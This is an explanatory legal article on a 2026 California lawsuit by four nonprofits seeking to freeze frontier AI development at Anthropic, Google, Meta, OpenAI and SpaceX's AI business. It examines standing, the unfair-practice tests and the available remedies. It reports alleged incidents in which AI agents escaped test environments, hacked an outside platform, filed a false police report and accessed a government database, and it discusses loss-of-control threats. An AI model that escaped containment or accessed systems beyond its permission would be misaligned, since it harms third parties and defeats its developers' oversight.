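# The November 2026 lawsuit asking a California court to freeze frontier AI development

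## The lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofit organisations sued five of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and asked a California judge to stop them from building anything more capable. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of SpaceX. The nonprofits filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its name, after the first party on each side, is *Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. v. Anthropic PBC et al.*

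In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which opened the case, Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits allege that the companies cannot reliably control the AI systems they already have, and that some of these systems have broken into other people's computers. They argue that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. They draw much of their support from the companies' own statements about the danger, of which they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite warnings from the heads of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and from a paper by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

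### The parties

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (the trading name of Future Tech Insights Inc.). An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), described them as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, is one of their lawyers.

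Press accounts speak of five companies, but the plaintiffs sued seven legal entities.

| Company | Entities sued | Best-known AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | Claude |
| Google | Google LLC | Gemini |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Meta AI |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC; OpenAI Foundation | ChatGPT |
| SpaceX's AI business | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC; SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | Grok |

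"PBC" stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit from which OpenAI's business grew. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is not one of the seven defendants. The rocket company SpaceX is not one either, although the plaintiffs use "SpaceX" as shorthand for its two AI entities. A court order generally binds only the parties to a case and those who act for them or together with them, so AI developers outside the suit, in the United States or abroad, could carry on as before whatever the judge decides.

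SpaceX Super Intelligence makes the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as xAI, and SpaceX, which he also runs, bought it in February 2026. Five months later, the business announced on the social network X that it was now called SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and on 4 October Musk wrote on X that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, noted that he gave no date. The two entities in the complaint have the new name in full, so the company had probably changed its name in its legal papers by 12 November.

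As Constantin explained, the president's order left the legal meaning unchanged for the time being, and "super intelligence" covered the same technology that American law already defined as AI. The new name is therefore no evidence that SpaceX has built superintelligence in the researchers' sense of AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. The plaintiffs do use the researchers' sense when they also accuse the companies of trying to develop superintelligence.

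### Frontier models and AI agents

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function. Its developers do not write its behaviour line by line. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text, computer code and other data well, and they then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The finished model works, but even its makers can explain only in part why it produces one output and not another. The plaintiffs have this in mind when they call the companies' systems "black boxes". (A system, in this context, is a model together with the software around it. ChatGPT is a system.)

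A frontier model is a model at the leading edge of capability at a given time, and the plaintiffs define the term in nearly those words. They tied their request to a date, and measure each company against the most capable system it had when they filed. A model drops behind the frontier when somebody builds a better one, and some model is always at the front, so a ban on frontier models as such would have no fixed content. It would apply to today's best system and, once that was gone, to the next best.

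An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. take their definition from an OpenAI guide, in which agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The model produces an instruction, such as a command to open a web page or run a program. Ordinary software runs the instruction and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction, and this loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. For example, an agent asked to repair a faulty program may open the files, change the code, run the tests and try again after a failure, whereas a chatbot would only give advice.

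Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an AI agent can act on computers, including other people's, so its mistakes can do damage without a person acting on them first. The complaint opens with an alleged example. In July 2026, the plaintiffs allege, hundreds of agents got out of the closed environments in which OpenAI was running them, reached the open internet and hacked an outside online platform, and OpenAI did not find out until days later. According to ABC News, the target was another AI company. The complaint also lists four smaller incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

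All five incidents involve agents from OpenAI or Anthropic. The opening pages of the complaint support the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX with warnings by their own leaders and researchers, and with a general allegation that "several" of the companies were investigating similar events. That does not clear the other three, but a judge has to find grounds for an order against each defendant separately, so the plaintiffs will need more than evidence about OpenAI to get an order against Meta.

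### How the case began, and what it asks for

Each of California's 58 counties has a superior court, the trial court where most disputes under state law start. In a civil case, one party, the plaintiff, asks the court for a remedy against another. Nobody faces prison, and the plaintiff can be a private person, an organisation or a government.

The case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint with the court's clerk. The complaint must state facts that, if true, would entitle the plaintiff to a remedy, and must demand that remedy. The clerk stamps it, gives it a case number and issues a summons, a formal notice that the defendant must respond. The plaintiff must then deliver both papers to every defendant, normally within 60 days of filing. Each defendant usually has 30 days from delivery to respond. It can file an answer, in which it admits or denies the allegations, or a demurrer, which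 is a request to dismiss a claim because it fails in law even if all its facts are true.

The clerk's stamp and case number appear on the first page of People of the State of California's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025), from a UCL case that the state brought against the streaming company Sling TV. The stamp is from the Los Angeles court and is dated 30 October 2025. The copy of the nonprofits' complaint on the website of Platkin's law firm has a blank where the case number would go, presumably because the lawyers posted the version they submitted.

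Everything in the complaint is still an allegation. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI news blog Bot Mutiny, reported that by 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. The companies may continue training and releasing models unless a judge grants an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending, and a permanent one follows judgment.

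Accounts differ on how much AI development the plaintiffs want to stop. Reuters, in a story reprinted as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), reported that they want an order against further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), in which one of the plaintiffs announced the case, also suggests a complete stop. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) gives the most specific account and describes narrower demands. It reports that the plaintiffs want to bar each company from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than its most capable system on the filing date. It also reports a separate request to bar the companies from letting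 AI systems conduct or direct, on their own, research into more capable ones.

The freeze is the ban on more capable systems. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) also uses the word for the suit's aim, and it fits the narrower request well. If EconoTimes has the terms right, the companies could keep selling everything they had on 12 November and could release new models that were no more capable than the old ones. The systems that the plaintiffs blame for this year's incidents could also stay in use.

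None of the reported requests is for money. The plaintiffs titled their filing a complaint "for injunctive relief". Under the UCL, private plaintiffs can obtain injunctions and the return of money or property that a defendant took from them, but not damages. Only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties, as California did against Sling TV.

### The argument in five steps

A court would have to accept the following numbered chain of propositions before it ordered the freeze. The chain is a reconstruction from the complaint and press accounts of it, as the plaintiffs do not present their case in this form.

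1. **The plaintiffs have lost money or property.** A private party can sue under the UCL only if the practice it complains of has cost it something. The four nonprofits say, according to ABC News, that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. EconoTimes mention such a shift at Irreplaceable Education Fund in particular.

2. **The companies' practices are unlawful or unfair.** Bot Mutiny list five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Another is the development of superintelligence or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in most or all cognitive work. The other three concern deployment: of systems that pose catastrophic risks, of systems that hack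 third parties' computers, and of systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with health, safety or the use of property that affects a whole community.

3. **Harm has occurred, and worse is threatened.** For the past the plaintiffs point to the incidents of 2026. For the future they point to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to a permanent loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers fail to prevent or stop them.

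4. **No safeguard short of stopping is adequate.** The companies, the plaintiffs write, have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. They do not understand the inner workings of their systems, no reliable method of controlling such systems exists, and the danger will grow with each gain in capability.

5. **A court can and should order the stop.** No other industry, the plaintiffs argue, may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable or regulate itself while it develops them. They want a judge to apply to AI developers the general law that binds every other business in California.

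The companies do not have to defeat every part of this case. If the nonprofits have not lost money or property within the meaning of the statute, the case ends, however dangerous the technology may be. Even if they have, and they also prove unlawful practices and real harm, the judge might order something narrower than a freeze, such as better containment of agents or outside testing before release. The suit differs from an ordinary demand that a company make its product safer because it claims that only a stop would be enough, and that claim is as much about the state of the science as about the law.

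The harms the plaintiffs say have already occurred are also far smaller than the ones they fear most, which have not happened. The past incidents are mostly hacking and unauthorised access, which are serious for the victims but far from catastrophic. The plaintiffs argue that both kinds of harm have the same cause, which is that developers cannot contain their agents. They say developers who could not keep this year's agents inside a test environment lack the means to contain much more capable ones, but are building them anyway. If a judge accepts this argument, the false police report in Philadelphia becomes an early sign of something far worse. Otherwise, a ban on all further progress by five companies would be a very large remedy for a handful of computer intrusions.

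## The four nonprofits and their right to sue

The plaintiffs need standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, which usually requires an injury of one's own. Here they must first show that they have lost money or property. Whether they can depends on what kind of organisations they are and how they used their staff before they sued. Challenging their standing may be the companies' easiest way to win.

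### The plaintiffs and their lawyers

Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. It campaigns on many issues, including drug prices, health care, trade, climate, money in politics and AI. Its website features articles such as "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately" and a piece on the environmental damage from competition in AI. The group raises funds from members and donors, and has its own litigators, who specialise in administrative law, constitutional law and government transparency.

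Heat Initiative is a child-safety group whose experts and advocates press technology companies to find and remove child sexual abuse material, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sarah Gardner*, a profile of its co-founder and chief executive. Gardner spent ten years at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against online child abuse, and at Heat she launched a multimillion-dollar campaign over such material in Apple's iCloud storage service. Heat's president and chief strategy officer is another former Thorn executive, according to World Without Exploitation's *Brooke Istook*. The group's earlier work on AI was about chatbots. With ParentsTogether, it produced a report on Character AI, a service on which teenagers talk to AI "friends". The report's main finding was that the bots were exposing children to sexual grooming and violent content, according to the notes to a podcast episode on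 Podfriend.

Brendan Steinhauser is chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, the only plaintiff with AI in its name. EconoTimes quoted him as saying that AI executives acknowledge they "cannot reliably control" the technology but keep developing it. Irreplaceable Education Fund gave the case its name, but neither EconoTimes nor the Associated Press identified the fund's leaders or funders in its report on the suit. The fund will probably have to disclose more about itself, because a group that claims a loss has to show what it was doing beforehand.

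The title page of the complaint lists three lawyers for the plaintiffs. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general, practises at his own firm in Newark. He is listed as "pro hac vice forthcoming", which means that he has no California licence and will ask the court's permission to appear in this one case. Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow LLP in Los Angeles and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology in Washington are both licensed in California.

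### Proposition 64 and the need for a loss

Until 2004, anybody could sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public, injured or not, so the plaintiffs' finances would not have mattered. Critics complained that lawyers were filing frivolous suits against small businesses without a client or any evidence of harm. California voters responded in November 2004 by passing Proposition 64, a ballot measure that requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost "money or property" because of the practice at issue. *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023), a California Supreme Court opinion by Justice Kelli Evans, describes this history and is the main authority on when an organisation can sue under the statute. Public prosecutors still don't need to have lost anything themselves, so California's attorney general could bring the nonprofits'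 claim without meeting this requirement.

"Injury in fact" is a phrase from federal constitutional law. The injury must be concrete, be the plaintiff's own, and have happened or be about to happen. The words "money or property" narrow this to economic injuries. A well-founded fear of human extinction therefore does not qualify, because everyone shares it and it does not by itself cost anyone money.

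Proposition 64 also stopped membership organisations from suing under the UCL over injuries to their members, as they often do elsewhere. Under a 2009 ruling that Evans cites, an organisation has to show an injury to itself. Public Citizen describes part of its litigation as "suing on behalf of our members", which is not enough under the UCL.

The loss can be very small, however. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), shoppers had bought locks whose "Made in U.S.A." label was allegedly false. The California Supreme Court held that they had lost money even though nothing was wrong with the locks, because with an accurate label they would not have bought them, or not at that price. A plaintiff need not put a figure on the loss, and an "identifiable trifle" is enough. The court listed four of the many forms economic injury can take. A plaintiff may pay too much or get too little in a deal, have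 a property interest reduced, be deprived of money to which it has a claim, or have to spend money on a transaction that would otherwise have been unnecessary. Organisations have relied on the last of these.

The size of the loss also doesn't limit the size of the order. As Evans noted, a plaintiff with a loss of its own may ask for an injunction that mainly benefits the public. If the nonprofits can prove that the companies caused them to lose a few weeks of staff time, they may ask for a freeze on a whole generation of AI systems, though they would still have to win on every other issue.

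### Staff time as a loss: the *Aetna* case

The insurer Aetna had contracts with networks of doctors who treated its customers at agreed rates. In 2009 it adopted a policy of warning doctors who referred patients outside the network and taking further action against those who persisted. The California Medical Association (CMA), which had more than 37,000 member physicians, heard about the policy from some of them in 2010. Its staff investigated, wrote a three-page guide for doctors facing termination, dealt with Aetna on doctors' behalf and asked two state departments to intervene. The CMA's general counsel estimated that this work took 200 to 250 hours. In July 2012 the CMA sued under the UCL for an injunction against the policy.

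The policy did not apply to the association itself, which would have paid its employees' salaries anyway. The trial court therefore ruled for Aetna without a trial, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The appeal judges reasoned that the association existed to help doctors against insurers, so these hours were typical of its work. They said that if the hours counted as a loss, any group could sue over its members' injuries by citing its own efforts to help them, and Proposition 64 had abolished suits of that kind.

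All seven justices of the California Supreme Court disagreed. Evans wrote that an organisation has limited staff hours, so to take on a new project it must either move staff from other work or hire more people. When it moves staff, it loses the value of the work they would otherwise have done, even though its payroll stays the same. She compared this with *Kwikset*, where the buyers had also received something for their money. She also relied on a 2015 appeal ruling about a restaurant that kept serving foie gras after California banned its sale. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, which had campaigned for the ban, took staff off other projects to investigate the restaurant and spent months urging the local authorities to act. The appeal court accepted that as an economic injury.

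Under *Aetna*, an organisation can sue only if it had a genuine mission before the dispute and the defendant's practice threatens that mission, at least in the organisation's view. It must also have spent resources responding to the practice, independently of the lawsuit.

Aetna also argued that the association had caused its own loss by choosing to fight. Evans accepted that the choice was voluntary "in one sense", but held that it followed directly from the policy. Aetna could easily have foreseen that doctors under threat would call the state's most prominent medical association, and that the association would help them.

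The United States Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported Aetna by imagining a lawyer who wants to sue travel agencies. The lawyer founds a group for openness in the travel industry, hires one person, and after a few weeks "diverts" that person to writing letters to the agencies. Evans thought such a group might well struggle to show a sincere mission apart from its planned lawsuit. Money that a plaintiff spends on gathering evidence for its own case does not give it the right to sue either, and a bail agency had lost in 2015 for that reason. The court found the association's evidence strong enough for a trial and sent the case back without deciding whether the association had lost money.

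Before this ruling, nonprofits and trade associations had found it hard to sue under the UCL. *California Supreme Court Rules on Unfair Competition Law*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warned that a wave of such suits might follow.

### What the four groups say they diverted

In wording reported by the Associated Press, the plaintiffs claim they took resources from "other planned work" because of harms threatened by each of the companies' models. The drafters probably had *Aetna* in mind. The planned work is the loss the groups claim, and the reference to each company matters because a plaintiff's loss has to result from the practice it is suing over. The Associated Press gave no hours, sums or abandoned projects for any of the four groups. A reasonably specific account of what each group gave up should be enough to survive a demurrer. Later the plaintiffs would need proof, such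 as budgets, timesheets and plans for the work they dropped.

Each nonprofit faces a different difficulty. Heat Initiative plainly has a mission apart from this lawsuit, which is keeping children safe online. A chatbot that grooms a teenager threatens that mission directly, but the threat from an agent that breaks into a government database is much less obvious. The chatbot report also concerned Character AI, which is not a defendant.

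Public Citizen's mission is so broad that almost any dangerous corporate conduct threatens it, and the companies may argue that such a general purpose cannot support standing. But Evans's doubts about groups with vague missions mostly concerned whether they did anything besides sue, and Public Citizen has campaigned for half a century. It may have more trouble separating its lawyers' hours on this case, which do not count, from the time its other staff spent on the same subject.

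The case fits the Alliance for Secure AI's mission almost perfectly, but diversion of resources is harder to show because a group that works only on AI has to say what it would have been doing instead. According to EconoTimes, Irreplaceable has alleged that it shifted from other work to AI risks, which is the right form of claim. A judge will want to know what the other work was and when the shift took place.

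Since all four nonprofits ask for the same order, one plaintiff with standing should be enough for the claim to proceed. Standing against each defendant is harder to show. If a group spent time responding to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, OpenAI's conduct caused that loss, and it is hard to see how Meta's did. The plaintiffs could reply that all five companies are racing to build more capable systems and that the nonprofits' staff were responding to the race. That would connect the loss to every defendant, but the causal link would be less direct than in *Aetna*, which involved one company's written policy. The public nuisance theory may also require a special injury, of a kind that the general public has not suffered.

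### An example: two employees change projects

Suppose an advocacy group with ten employees has campaigned on AI for three years. An AI company's agents break into several outside computer systems, and the group takes two people off a project about fake images in schools. For twelve weeks they write a guide to help small clinics recognise an intrusion by an AI agent, take calls from clinics and ask regulators to act. They then spend four weeks helping lawyers draft a complaint. At 40 hours a week each, they work 1,280 hours in total. The last 320 don't count because they served the lawsuit. The remaining 960 are about four times what the CMA claimed.

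On these facts the group very likely has standing. Ordinary work can still count as a loss if it displaced other work, and here the project on fake images stopped. The company would argue that the group exists to campaign on AI, would have paid both employees to do so anyway, and simply had a new topic after the incident. The Court of Appeal took that view in *Aetna*, but the California Supreme Court rejected it.

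Small changes to the facts would weaken the group's position. If the two employees had already been working on escaped agents and just added the latest incident to their material, they gave up no other work and the group lost nothing. If they spent the twelve weeks giving interviews and lobbying for a halt to AI development, the school project still suffered, but the company would have a better argument. Evans mentioned in a footnote that a federal appeals court had refused standing to an organisation because the only threat was to its "pure issue-advocacy". The same federal court later doubted that advocacy can be sharply separated from other activities. Evans did not have to settle the question, because the CMA had been serving its members and not just lobbying on abstract issues.

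This is probably the four nonprofits' weakest point, since such groups do a lot of campaigning. The foie gras ruling helps them because the animal group had spent most of its time trying to persuade officials, but those officials had a specific ban to enforce against a specific restaurant. Evans also quoted a warning from a federal case that an organisation cannot create an injury by "simply choosing to spend money fixing a problem" that would not otherwise affect it. The companies will probably argue that any danger from AI affects these four groups no more than it affects anyone else. The nonprofits could answer that well with evidence that parents, consumers or victims of an intrusion came to them for help.

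### The stricter federal rule

Claims like these have become harder to bring in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024; official summary on Justia), the United States Supreme Court rejected a challenge by four anti-abortion medical associations and several doctors to the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The associations argued that the agency had forced them to set aside other priorities to conduct their own studies, draft petitions and educate the public. The nonprofits make much the same argument against the AI companies. The justices held unanimously that an organisation without any other concrete injury "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to gather information and campaign against what the defendant does.

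The associations had relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a fair-housing group in Richmond, Virginia, sued over racial steering, the practice of directing black and white customers to different homes. The steering had impaired the group's housing counselling and referral service. In 2024 the justices called *Havens* "an unusual case" and declined to extend it. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued that the court had in effect abandoned *Havens*. National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update* said more cautiously that groups may now have to show harm to their "core business activities" and not to their advocacy. The cautious reading fits the official summary better, because the court distinguished *Havens* rather than overruling it.

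This matters in California because Evans had relied on *Havens* and the federal decisions that followed it, eleven months before the Supreme Court narrowed them. Proposition 64 expressly took its idea of injury from the federal Constitution, so the companies can argue that California's rule should now narrow too. The argument is serious, but a San Francisco trial judge has little room to act on it. *Aetna* interprets a California statute, and the state's lower courts must follow it until the California Supreme Court overrules it or the law changes. Evans also treated the federal cases only as persuasive, and had already concluded from *Kwikset* that diverted staff time is an economic loss.

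| | UCL claim in a California court | Claim in a federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Type of injury | Loss of money or property, however small | Any concrete injury, economic or not |
| Staff time spent opposing the defendant | Counts if it answers a threat to an existing mission and is separate from the lawsuit | Does not count if the group only gathered information and campaigned |
| Link to the defendant | The loss must result from the practice | The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct |
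| Effect of the order | Not part of the standing test | The order must be likely to remedy the injury |

The last row also favours the nonprofits. AI developers outside the suit could carry on during a freeze, so a federal judge could ask at the outset whether it would relieve the plaintiffs of the work they complain about. The judge in San Francisco can weigh that doubt against the freeze when deciding what to order, but cannot deny the plaintiffs standing because of it. Moving the case to federal court, known as removal, might not help the companies, because a federal court that finds the plaintiffs lack standing must generally send a removed case back to state court.

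## Unlawful and unfair business practices under California law

Even if they have standing, the nonprofits must show that the companies did something the UCL prohibits. California has no statute against building a more capable AI system, so the nonprofits have to show that the companies' work falls under the UCL's very general wording.

### Three kinds of prohibited practice

Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code defines unfair competition as "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" or misleading advertising. Despite the name, the defendant need not have competed with anyone. Courts treat "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" as separate grounds, usually called branches, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one.

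The fraudulent branch covers practices likely to deceive the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought his own UCL case against OpenAI four days after the nonprofits filed theirs. He calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The nonprofits would struggle to use this branch the same way, because so much of their case depends on the companies having told the truth about the danger. They rely on the unlawful and unfair branches, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary on the 63-page complaint.

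Under the unlawful branch, a court "borrows" a violation of another law and treats it as a violation of the UCL. The borrowed law can be almost any federal, state or local law, civil or criminal, and the plaintiff doesn't need a right to sue under it. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a corporation sued a supermarket chain for allegedly selling cigarettes to children. A section of the Penal Code banned such sales but gave private parties no right to sue over them. The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the UCL provided that right.

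Borrowing is simplest when the other law is specific. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al.*, a case about computer code for 3D-printed guns, the California Attorney General pairs the UCL with two sections of the Civil Code, so a judge can compare the defendants' conduct with what those sections forbid.

The unfair branch can cover conduct that no other law forbids. The California Supreme Court explained why in 1935, writing that legislators could not list in advance all the schemes that "the fertility of man's invention would contrive". This branch suits a new technology better than the unlawful branch, but it gives a judge much less guidance.

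### What a court can order

Under section 17203, a court may issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Because the section covers proposed conduct, the nonprofits don't have to wait until a company has finished the system they fear. The section also allows whatever orders "may be necessary to prevent" the practice, which ties any order to the wrong the plaintiffs have proved.

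Restitution, the return of what a defendant took, is of little use to the nonprofits. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a broker lost a commission of more than $30 million, allegedly because a rival bidder bribed South Korean officials. The California Supreme Court ruled that the broker could not recover the rival's profits under the UCL because the money had never belonged to the broker. Similarly, the nonprofits spent staff time on their own projects, so the companies have nothing of theirs to give back. Under *Kwikset*, the case about the mislabelled locks, this does not stop the nonprofits from seeking an injunction.

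The state can ask for more. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Bonta is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

A judge decides a UCL claim without a jury and has discretion over the remedy even after finding a violation. The nonprofits therefore have to persuade the same judge that the practice is illegal and that stopping it is wise.

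### The five practices and the laws behind them

Bot Mutiny lists the five practices without naming the law each one allegedly breaks. The only borrowed law in the published accounts is public nuisance, which the plaintiffs apply to the companies' conduct as a whole. The Associated Press reported their claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, and California's nuisance statute uses similar terms. The right-hand column below shows the other laws that most closely fit each practice, though the plaintiffs are not known to have cited them.

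| Practice called unlawful | Specific law reported | Closest other law |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | None beyond public nuisance | SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, makes companies plan for risks from their internal use of models but does not ban the practice |
| Developing AGI or superintelligence | None beyond public nuisance | No close match |
| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | None beyond public nuisance | SB 53 requires safety plans and disclosure, and allows deployment |
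| Deploying systems that hack third parties | None beyond public nuisance | Federal and state computer-crime laws, which generally require intent or knowledge |
| Deploying systems that can escape control | None beyond public nuisance | SB 53 requires reports of some serious incidents |

Of the practices at issue, hacking is the closest to something the law already bans. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers, and lets people who suffer damage or loss sue. But Congress wrote the law with human intruders in mind, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) pointed out that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. One provision covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A plaintiff could argue that a company recklessly caused damage by running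 a highly capable model without proper containment, but would still have to show that the access was intentional. OpenAI may have been careless about where its agents could go without intending them to enter anyone's system.

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, helps the plaintiffs somewhat. It bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But it doesn't supply the intent that a computer-crime statute requires. It also applies to harm that the AI caused to the plaintiff, and none of the four nonprofits is known to have been a target of the agents.

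Two of the five practices, recursive self-improvement and the pursuit of AGI, concern development rather than deployment. Courts read the phrase "business practice" broadly, and the companies do this research to build products, so it would be a weak argument that laboratory research isn't a business practice until somebody sells the result.

The bigger problem for the plaintiffs is that the claims with the clearest legal basis give the least support for a freeze. If a judge finds that a company's agents hacked outsiders illegally, the obvious order is to keep agents away from outsiders' computers. An order against all more capable systems follows much more naturally from a finding that the pursuit of superintelligence is unlawful, but public nuisance appears to be the plaintiffs' only legal basis for that finding. Even then, the freeze would cover more than the pursuit of superintelligence,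 because it would also block a new model that was slightly better than the last and nowhere near superintelligence. Their second request, a ban on AI systems conducting or directing AI research on their own, fits recursive self-improvement much more closely.

### Three tests of unfairness

If public nuisance fails, the plaintiffs can still rely on the unfair branch. California's appeal courts have used three tests of unfairness in consumer cases, and the state's Supreme Court has not chosen among them. The nonprofits are not consumers in the ordinary sense, but they are not the companies' competitors either, and a judge would most likely start from the consumer tests.

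Under the balancing test, the oldest test for unfairness, the judge weighs the harm a practice does to its victims against its usefulness. This test suits the plaintiffs best because the harm they allege is extremely severe. It also usually requires evidence from both sides, so a claim based on it has a good chance of surviving a demurrer.

The judge would find it hard to weigh the benefits of a more capable system against its risks. Suppose the system would bring benefits worth $100 billion but might cause a catastrophe that the judge values at $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the benefits are a thousand times greater. If the chance is one in 50, the expected harm is $200 billion and the system looks unfair. These figures are invented, but the result in the real case would depend just as heavily on a probability that nobody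 knows how to measure. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That is a personal estimate about the technology as a whole, and a judge would need to know how much of the danger comes from the systems the freeze would stop.

The companies can point to AI's uses in medicine, banking and research, but the freeze would leave their existing products on sale. The only benefits at stake are the additional ones that better systems would bring. This helps the plaintiffs when those benefits are weighed against the harm, but the same reasoning also limits the harm that counts. If the systems available in November can already break into computers, a freeze would not remove that danger.

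Hetzscholdt objected that the plaintiffs tend to treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Nobody can predict with certainty how an aircraft or a medicine will behave, yet society permits both because people can assess, limit and monitor the risks. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because regulators have to approve a new airliner or prescription drug before it goes on the market, and California requires no such approval for a frontier model. The plaintiffs could reply that their complaint is about this lack of required approval.

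**An existing legislative policy.** Other courts thought the balancing test left too much to a judge's personal views. They require the plaintiff to connect the alleged unfairness to a policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, which lawyers call the tethering test. The practice must offend the policy behind the law, but it need not break the law itself.

The plaintiffs have some support under this test. When California's legislators passed SB 53 in 2025, they recorded a concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, unless companies developed it with diligence and reasonable precaution. The state's computer-crime laws express a policy against unauthorised access. A company that keeps running agents it cannot contain arguably goes against both policies. But companies could satisfy both by developing AI carefully, and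 neither is a policy against more capable AI, so this test supports an order for better safeguards much more readily than a freeze.

Some appeal courts use the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) test for unfair practices. The FTC is the national consumer protection agency. Under its test, the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

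The nonprofits would have a strong argument that victims could not avoid the injury. A website owner can choose not to use ChatGPT but has little control over whether somebody else's agent attacks the site. The nonprofits could also argue that the injury is substantial, since the federal standard covers likely injuries as well as those that have occurred. The companies would reply that website owners and government agencies aren't consumers of their products. They would also argue that the benefits outweigh the injury, a question as uncertain here as under the balancing test. On competition, they would argue that a freeze on five companies would leave their rivals free to catch up.

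None of the three tests rules out the unfairness claim from the start. The plaintiffs have their best chance under the balancing test, where they could win a freeze if the judge accepted their view of the probabilities. They could satisfy the tethering test and still get only an order for better containment.

### Does SB 53 permit frontier development?

The companies' most direct reply is that California has already decided to deal with frontier AI by regulating it. They would rely on *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999), the California Supreme Court's leading decision on the limits of the UCL.

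Los Angeles Cellular was one of only two companies licensed to provide mobile phone service in its area. It sold telephones below cost to attract subscribers and made its money on their calls. Cel-Tech sold telephones but not phone service, so it could not match those prices. California had a statute against below-cost sales, but it applied only if the seller meant to injure competitors, and the trial judge had found no such purpose. Cel-Tech argued that the sales were unfair even if they did not violate that statute.

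The justices held that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL against conduct that the legislature has permitted, a protection lawyers call a safe harbour. They added that judges may not impose "their own notions of the day as to what is fair or unfair". But they said a law does not create a safe harbour merely by failing to make an activity unlawful. It must actually bar the UCL claim or "clearly permit the conduct". The statute on below-cost sales did neither, so Los Angeles Cellular had no safe harbour and the case went back to the trial court.

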